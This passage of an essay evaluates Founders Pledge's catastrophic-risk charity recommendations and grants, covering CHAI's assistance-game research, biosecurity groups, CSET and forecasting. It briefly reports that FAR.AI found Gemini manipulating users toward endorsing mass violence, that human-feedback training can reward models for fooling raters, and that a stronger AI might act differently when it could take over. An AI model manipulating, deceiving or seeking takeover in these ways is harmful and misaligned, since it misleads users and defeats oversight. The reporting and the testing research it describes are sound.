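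*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) returns to the problem of teaching, this time with machines that interpret people's behaviour as though no machine were there to help. Even flawless behaviour can leave such a machine in doubt, because an action that suits the true goal may suit a rival goal equally well. Suppose the true goal has one best action, and the rival has two, including that one. A machine that starts with even odds and sees the shared action will then give the true goal a probability of only two in three. The proposed remedy is for people to choose actions that teach and for machines to read them that way, much as in the staples example.

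### From theory to Minecraft

In 2016 a reviewer for NeurIPS asked for real experiments showing that the approach worked in practice, and these took a long time to produce. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation needed by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. But the problems researchers could handle stayed small, with fewer than 20 possible goals.

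The largest advance came in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), by a Berkeley team that included Russell and Anca Dragan. The team built an assistant that helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the player's plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. Each block correctly placed or removed earns a point, and each mistake loses one.

A standard trial-and-error training method failed at this. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the hidden plan and the person's next moves, and a search procedure adapted from the one that mastered Go and chess uses those predictions to choose what to do. The team trained it with a simulated player based partly on recordings of five people.

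Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with one trained to imitate an expert human helper, roughly as companies fine-tune language models on example answers. With a simulated player, the imitator built about 3% of the house and AssistanceZero about 26%. The player needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the imitator and 179 with AssistanceZero. Real participants then built the same house with each kind of help, in random order after a practice round. On a five-point scale, they rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and a human expert's at 4.0. Laidlaw and colleagues call AssistanceZero "nearly as helpful" as the expert in one place and describe a "sizeable gap" between them in another. The ratings fit the second description better.

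Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it would remove the others. As in the off-switch game, the assistant treated a correction as evidence about what the person wanted. But the experiment had no off switch, and the assistant had no reason to resist a player, so the experiment is much better evidence that assistance games can produce useful helpers than that they produce safe ones.

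The Minecraft experiment is also somewhat removed from the language models in use today. Laidlaw and colleagues call reinforcement learning from human feedback the dominant method for training assistants. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer, which can reward it for fooling them. The team didn't test against the full method, which is hard to apply in Minecraft, and they describe assistance games as "poorly studied" for training assistants.

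They sketch how a language-model version could work. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it over many turns, and another model would judge whether the task got done. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear, and less reason to make bad work look good. But the method would depend on the simulated user and the judge being accurate, which is a new form of Carey's worry. As of 2025, this was a plan for future research.

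Assistance games were only part of CHAI's output. Russell's 2022 report lists 54 papers between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, and *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) lists 32 by student researchers in the following reporting year. The lists are generous, since they include general machine learning work by affiliated professors, but they also contain safety work on current systems. For instance, one group found a simple strategy that beat superhuman Go programs but would not have fooled any human player.

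### Where the people went

Open Philanthropy funded CHAI's launch largely to help build the field of AI safety. Its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* argues that a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to take up the subject and would establish it within mainstream computer science. CHAI accordingly sent most of its papers to the leading general AI conferences.

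By CHAI's count, ten students finished doctorates between mid-2020 and April 2023, though one of the destinations it lists for them, Oregon State, is where a postdoctoral researcher went. CHAI (2021) announced several of the moves below, and the progress reports and CHAI's *People* record the others.

| Person | Role at CHAI | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctoral student | Assistant professor, MIT |
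| Rohin Shah | Doctoral student | Safety researcher, DeepMind |
| Adam Gleave | Doctoral student | Co-founder and head of FAR.AI |
| Michael Dennis | Doctoral student, 2016–23 | Researcher, Google DeepMind |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Doctoral student, 2013–18 | Assistant professor, Princeton |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Doctoral student | Professor, Carnegie Mellon |
| Karthika Mohan | Postdoctoral researcher | Assistant professor, Oregon State |
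| Alex Turner | Research fellow, 2022–23 | Alignment researcher, Google DeepMind |
| Thanard Kurutach | Doctoral student | Research engineer, Cruise (self-driving cars) |
| Cody Wild | Research engineer | Google Research |

This is a strong list for a small centre. Not everyone on it went into safety, and able Berkeley students would have found good jobs anyway, but several now train or employ other safety researchers. Gleave's FAR.AI is the clearest example. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), FAR.AI's account of its December event, reports that more than 300 researchers attended. Founders Pledge recommended FAR.AI in 2024.

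CHAI's workshop also grew, from 85 people in 2019 to more than 200 in 2023. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) gives a guest list of about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers for the tenth workshop, in June 2026.

### Russell in public

Russell's book *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019 and has appeared in at least five other languages. In 2021 he became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, which by CHAI's estimate reached tens of millions of people. Governments became much more interested after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the first half of 2023 Russell's diary included a meeting at 10 Downing Street, another with Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's staff, calls with negotiators of the EU's AI Act, and several days of meetings in Beijing. He also signed the open letter calling for a pause on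 giant AI experiments.

CHAI's access to policy discussions is easier to document than its influence on them. The most specific claim in the 2023 report is that Russell was "instrumental" in having the AI Act treat recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, as high-risk. That claim referred to a draft, and the law the EU adopted in 2024 doesn't list social media recommenders as high-risk. Jonathan Stray, a CHAI scientist, had a smaller but more definite success when a brief he co-wrote on social media algorithms came up in oral argument at the US Supreme Court.

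CHAI has stayed involved in the debate since then. Its *News* for October 2023 covers a joint call by Chinese and Western scientists for work to prevent unacceptable risks from AI, and in 2024 Stray co-wrote an article on AI's threat to elections. Russell has probably done as much as any academic to make the subject respectable, as Founders Pledge hoped. But he was already prominent when it recommended him, and he would have had an audience without its members' money.

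### What donations in 2019 could have added

Open Philanthropy's founding grant to CHAI was $5,555,550 over five years. Open Philanthropy gave even odds that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. Russell thought the budget could eventually reach about $7 million. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, a page from Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, now lists a January 2021 renewal of $11,955,246 over five years. That is about $2.4 million a year, more than double the rate of the first grant.

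The renewal would have ended around the start of 2026, and it is unclear what has replaced it. CHAI's current size is also uncertain. The 2022 report lists 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of 5, but CHAI had given Founders Pledge the same figures earlier, so they probably date from 2020. The 2023 report still names Russell as faculty director, and the undated *People* page lists him among the faculty with Satinder Singh Baveja of the University of Michigan.

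Much of the work that made CHAI attractive in 2019 was already done. The assistance game paper appeared in June 2016, two months before the founding grant, and the off-switch paper followed that November. *Human Compatible* came out about seven months after Founders Pledge published its report, too soon for new donations to have made much difference. Dennis and Fisac had both started their doctorates by 2016. AssistanceZero came later, but Laidlaw and colleagues say Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation funded it.

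A gift in 2019 would most plausibly have paid for extra students or postdoctoral researchers. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records that Open Philanthropy added $200,000 over two years for this purpose in November 2019. Around the same time, Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative $705,000 to fund machine learning researchers and other support for CHAI. It later paid $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and $500,000 for interns.

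These grants suggest that CHAI had good uses for more money despite its two years of reserves, which supports the recommendation. They also show that its main funder was ready to fund those uses, so a member's $100,000 that spring might only have replaced half of the $200,000 grant.

Founders Pledge's gift of roughly $2 million in 2021 was large enough to matter more, since it nearly matched a year of Open Philanthropy's renewed support. But CHAI's reports show no obvious jump in its size afterwards. It added three postdoctoral researchers and two graduate students in the year to spring 2023, compared with eight students in the 18 months to the end of 2021. The gift may have gone to existing staff and students or into reserves. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* lists CHAI but gives no amount or results.

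## The other four recommendations and what Founders Pledge funds now

Apart from Tetlock's forecasting research, the other recommendations were for groups that work mainly through governments. Their influence is harder to trace than CHAI's, because officials rarely record whose advice they took and much of the evidence comes from the organisations themselves.

### The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security

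Founders Pledge's *Center for Health Security* describes the centre as a trusted adviser to the US government and the leader in policy research on catastrophic biological risks. About a third of the centre's work concerned those risks. The rest dealt with epidemics more generally, but Founders Pledge expected much of it to help with catastrophic ones too.

The centre was best known for its pandemic exercises. In Clade X, on 15 May 2018, ten prominent people played US leaders in a day of simulated National Security Council meetings, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X*. The centre helped to run the exercise again in January 2019, and CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019) lists three members of Congress and two senior administration officials among the players. In October 2019, the centre, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation simulated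 a pandemic caused by a fictional coronavirus, about two months before COVID-19 appeared.

The exercises reached people with power and dealt with the right kind of disaster. The United States still entered 2020 short of tests and masks, so it is hard to argue that the exercises did much for preparedness.

The centre turned most of its effort to Covid-19 early that year. By November it had advised the White House, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the World Health Organization, and was still publishing at least three situation reports a week. (The university's famous map of cases came from a different centre.) Founders Pledge also credits the centre it recommended with an influential role in an earlier US pause on funding for experiments that could give flu, SARS and MERS viruses new abilities. That may be the centre's most direct reduction in risk, but the government lifted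 the pause in 2017.

The most awkward item is the Global Health Security Index, which the centre published in 2019 with the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, but both handled COVID-19 badly in 2020. The index measured countries' resources, which poorly predicted how well their leaders would use them.

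The centre has remained well funded since. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave it another $10 million over three years. Around 2024, Founders Pledge added $539,800 specifically for pressing Congress to stockpile reusable respirators, which work against any airborne germ. Founders Pledge's *Two recent grants supporting next-gen PPE policy advocacy* explains that in an extreme pandemic most people could stay at home, but power and food workers could not, and disposable masks might not protect them well enough.

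Founders Pledge expected the grant to roughly triple the centre's spending on this work, which implies that the centre had been spending about $270,000. This is a much better estimate of what a donation adds than anything Founders Pledge had published about CHAI. The grant's results should also be easier to check than those of most advocacy, although the government doesn't disclose everything in the stockpile.

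### The Nuclear Threat Initiative and synthetic DNA

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) had long worked on nuclear security and had a newer biological programme. According to Founders Pledge's *Nuclear Threat Initiative’s Global Biological Policy and Programs*, one of the programme's most promising projects was on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Laboratories routinely order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. To screen an order, a company compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is before making anything. In 2020 no law required this. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that screens risks losing business to one that doesn't. NTI brought companies, scientists and officials together to design a common screening system that any company could use.

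That project led NTI to launch a permanent body in 2024, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Giving What We Can's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity programme* describes IBBIS as developing tools and strengthening international norms. Founders Pledge later recommended IBBIS separately. Of the five recommendations, this is the clearest case of a plan in the write-up becoming a lasting institution.

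NTI also created a way for private donors to support the Biological Weapons Convention, whose annual budget was only about $1.5 million. It helped start a biosecurity initiative at Africa's public health agency, and the initiative hired its first full-time employee in 2020.

The main weakness of voluntary screening is that someone planning an attack can look for a company that doesn't do it. IBBIS can make screening cheaper and more consistent, but only governments can make it compulsory. Benchtop machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory create another gap, and NTI was already working on this problem in 2020.

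The endorsement behind this recommendation was better documented than the one for CHAI. Open Philanthropy's grant write-up had called NTI "one of the most effective non-governmental organizations" reducing the risk from weapons of mass destruction. But by 2020 Jaime Yassif, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2017 biosecurity suggestions, had moved to NTI's biological programme. Founders Pledge openly listed her old job among the team's strengths. Such moves are common in a small field, but they are a reason not to treat a funder's praise as an outside check.

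Members' gifts probably made little difference to IBBIS. Open Philanthropy gave NTI's biological programme $8.5 million in 2020 alone, and EA Forum's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* puts its total at more than $20.4 million by July 2022.

### CSET, the Pentagon and chips

Founders Pledge recommended CSET mainly because of its founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It acknowledged that CSET's track record was short and that new organisations are riskier to fund.

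CSET supplied two case studies of its influence, one of which Founders Pledge could publish. CSET researchers took part in workshops while the Defense Department was drafting its ethical principles for AI. The principles came out in early 2020 and call for systems to be reliable and safe. The department's supporting documents list two CSET staff as consultants. This is evidence that CSET had access, but not that it changed the principles. Founders Pledge found no in-depth analysis of CSET's role or of how valuable the principles were.

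CSET's work on computer chips probably mattered more. From 2020 its researchers, notably Saif Khan, argued that the United States and its allies should restrict China's access to the machines that make advanced chips. The US government imposed broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. By then Khan had joined the National Security Council staff, and Matheny had left CSET for the White House in early 2021. CSET had aimed to place its people in such jobs. Many others in Washington also wanted the controls, so CSET's share of the credit is uncertain.

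It is also unclear whether the controls reduced catastrophic risk. They may have slowed China's AI development and given American companies more room to be careful. But they may also have intensified a rivalry that pushes both countries to neglect safety, and easing that rivalry is now the main aim of Founders Pledge's own programme. A donor who cares about extinction needs to know which effect is larger, and evidence of influence on the controls doesn't show this.

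CSET continued to operate after Matheny left. By July 2022 it had more than 50 full-time staff and over $100 million for the following five years, according to the EA Forum. It now also funds other groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists CSET among the principal backers of FAR.AI, the safety organisation run by a former CHAI student.

### Tetlock's forecasting research

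Tetlock's research was the most openly speculative choice. Founders Pledge thought it could be enormously valuable but would quite probably produce no usable tool for forecasting catastrophes.

Founders Pledge helped pay for a paper in which Tetlock, Ezra Karger and Pavel Atanasov describe ten obstacles to forecasting such risks and possible ways around them. One obstacle is that precise questions tend to be narrower than the vague ones people care about. Goth, Clare and Ruhl (2022) renewed the recommendation that March in *Professor Philip Tetlock’s research on improving judgments of existential risk*. By then Founders Pledge no longer thought the work's value depended on forecasting decades ahead. Forecasters could also estimate how much a policy would reduce a risk over the next few months, and Founders Pledge hoped to use the same method on its own grants.

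Tetlock and his colleagues put many of these ideas into practice in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons, and 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then debated them within their own group, and then worked in mixed teams, with rewards for persuasive explanations. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers, a technique called reciprocal scoring.

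| Median estimate of the chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. This matters to donors because cutting the risk by a given fraction saves about eight times as many expected lives on the experts' figures. Superforecasters could discount the experts' estimate because people who worry about a risk are more likely to become experts on it, while experts could object that superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions that resolved within months or a few years.

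Some of the short-term forecasts can now be checked. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which AI systems did in July 2025. Both groups badly underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low estimates for AI, but it doesn't establish the experts' 3% estimate, since a forecaster who underestimates how fast AI will improve can still be right about whether people will keep control of it.

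Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *About FRI* lists ongoing panels on AI progress, biological weapons and nuclear risk, and forecasts of what particular policies would achieve. The research has therefore delivered much more than Founders Pledge had told members to count on, but it described the disagreement on the largest question without resolving it.

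### A fund of its own

In 2022 Founders Pledge opened its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. Anyone can give to the fund and let its managers choose the grants, much as Daniel Dewey had done with his own donations. A fund can also pay for a single project, or act on a brief political opportunity, without asking each donor to assess it.

Founders Pledge also began to publish its own long guides, first on nuclear weapons, then on biological risks, then on AI. In the biological guide, it looks for measures that work against many kinds of pathogen, still work in the worst pandemics and influence how governments spend their much larger budgets. The respirator grant meets all three criteria. *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* recommended IBBIS and SecureBio, which develops technologies and policies against extreme biological risks. Open Philanthropy's Andrew Snyder-Beattie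 was one of two outside experts who reviewed the guide, and Founders Pledge published both reviews. In 2020, it had only reported that Open Philanthropy recommended a charity.

### The four AI choices of 2024

The AI guide came out in June 2024 with a 140-page technical report by Tom Barnes, a Founders Pledge researcher who had spent part of that year working on AI policy inside the UK government. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* warned that general, highly capable systems were likely within a couple of decades and possible within a few years. Barnes thought that companies were racing to build them without enough caution and that governments were unprepared. Founders Pledge named four priorities, with one organisation for each:

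- global resilience: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK policy think tank
- government capacity: the Institute for Law and AI
- coordination between the major players: the Effective Institutions Project
- technical safety research: FAR AI, as FAR.AI then styled itself

The 2019 report covered both technical research and governance. The emphasis on resilience was newer, and meant preparing in case prevention failed, for instance with contingency plans and reliable ways to shut down a dangerous system.

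Barnes had argued that companies underinvest in safety because society bears the harm. One commenter on Founders Pledge's EA Forum announcement replied that an AI that killed everyone would kill its developers too, so the real problem was ignorance of what AI would do. That is only partly right, because a developer who shares the danger still bears a tiny part of the total loss and may keep much of the profit. But the distinction affects which remedy fits, since a tax or liability rule addresses the harm to others, while testing and research address the ignorance.

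The commenter also disputed the guide's claim that developers must align a powerful AI on the first try, arguing that early general systems are too weak to take over, so developers get many attempts and learn from each. This is a fair point about the systems of the time, but it is less reassuring if a stronger system behaves differently because it could succeed in taking over, which is the risk the guide describes.

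Founders Pledge says it evaluated all four organisations itself, and its published reasoning for FAR AI supports that, since *FAR AI* doesn't appeal to Open Philanthropy. It cites the group's discovery of weaknesses in superhuman Go programs, its tests of GPT-4 and its meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. But the write-up is short and gives no budget, funding gap or estimate of impact per dollar. It asserts that FAR AI "stands out" from other giving opportunities without comparing it with any. Members therefore got a more independent judgement than they did in 2019, but they still had no better idea of what their money would add.

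Founders Pledge still has some ties to the larger funder, Open Philanthropy, which gave it general support of $1 million in 2021 and $2.25 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also one of FAR.AI's main backers. This overlap is weak evidence that Founders Pledge defers to the larger funder, since two funders can independently reach the same view of a good organisation. But it means the older question about room for more funding still applies.

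### Paying rivals to talk

The fund's grants in 2025 looked little like either list of recommendations. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* records $1,676,315 to ten grantees, with these rounded amounts:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin Center and American Enterprise Institute | $400,000 | How to end a nuclear war once it has begun |
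| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | US–China–Russia talks on nuclear weapons and strategy |
| Center for a New American Security | $250,000 | AI talks between the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| INHR | $200,000 | US–China talks on AI and biological risks |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | Expertise on AI and biosecurity for the US government |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US–China talks on advanced AI |
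| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | Journalism about AI |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Teaching arms control specialists about AI |
| Brookings and Hoover Institutions | $50,000 | Briefing US officials on US–China AI talks |
| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Backchannel talks between nuclear powers |

Six of the ten, with about 55% of the money, were for diplomacy, mostly unofficial talks between experts and former officials. The theory is that these people can speak more freely than governments and stay in contact when official relations break down. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* calls cooperation between great powers "a precondition" for getting safely through the arrival of transformative technology.

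Neglectedness is a big part of the case. Founders Pledge estimates that all philanthropy together spends only $1–4 million a year on backchannel talks involving the United States. Its own diplomacy grants in 2025 came to about $930,000, between a quarter and nearly all of that. A gift here is far less likely to replace another funder's money than a gift to CSET was in 2019. The drawback is that success is very hard to observe, because conversations that help prevent a war leave no clear trace to distinguish them from those that achieve nothing.

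Nuclear weapons also became more prominent than in 2019, when none of the recommendations was for nuclear work. In 2025, roughly $690,000 went to mainly nuclear projects. Founders Pledge also helped start a consortium of nuclear funders, which received nearly 500 applications in its first round and chose 12 projects for $5.44 million in funding.

Some of this work began inside Founders Pledge. It developed the nuclear war project with the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, drawing on research by its own Christian Ruhl into limiting the damage after deterrence fails. Founders Pledge is therefore much more than an adviser, and it is judging ideas it helped develop.

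### The grants of 2026

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totaling about $1.16 million, including $200,000 that its community gave directly. Two-thirds of the total was for testing AI models, which fits the commenter's view that the problem is ignorance.

FAR.AI received the largest grant, $500,000. Its researchers had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused the same request when they made it directly. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The grant was less than 2% of the $30 million in commitments FAR.AI had raised the year before, but it was for a specific and urgent project, similar manipulation tests for the EU AI Office, which was due to gain enforcement powers on 2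 August.

Apart Research received $200,000 for related work, and the EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 to make test results comparable across models. Future Matters received $301,600 to coordinate about 130 organisations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $100,000 for polling and press work to defend the UK's AI Security Institute, which Founders Pledge feared was losing political support. So at least two of the four 2024 choices still receive money from the fund or its community.

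In October the fund returned to nuclear risk. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists $250,000 for three projects, one on AI and nuclear weapons, one on conflict in space that could turn nuclear, and one on an independent centre for tracking satellites.

None of the five charities recommended earlier is among the 2025 grantees or the recipients of these eight 2026 grants. The fund's latest grant that clearly went to one of them was the respirator grant to the Center for Health Security. Yet Founders Pledge's *The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, an undated notice still online in June 2026, calls the centre one of its "top recommended charities". Members can still give to the centre directly, but Founders Pledge now mostly funds other work.

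The fund also has plenty of money and things it wants to spend it on. Donors gave it $8.25 million in 2025, about three-quarters of all it had ever received, and it held $7.46 million that December. Founders Pledge said it would spend the vast majority "in the coming quarters". The eight grants used about $1.2 million of the fund's own money, so most of that balance is still unspent unless the fund has made several other grants.

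This work is a small part of what Founders Pledge does. Its *Impact Summary* (2026) reports that members and the public had given about $493 million to its recommendations by March 2026. The fund had granted $3.57 million by the end of 2025, or 0.7% of that. The share for catastrophic risk as a whole is larger because some donors give directly, including the member or members behind the 2021 gift to CHAI and the outside philanthropists who granted $5.7 million on the fund managers' advice in 2023 and early 2024. Still, a single grant of $23 million to DEPLOY/US, a climate group, in December 2025 was more than six times what the fund had paid out in total.

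According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, contributions to the programme reached $10.8 million in 2025, nearly four times the 2024 total. Members granted almost $298 million to charities of all kinds that year.
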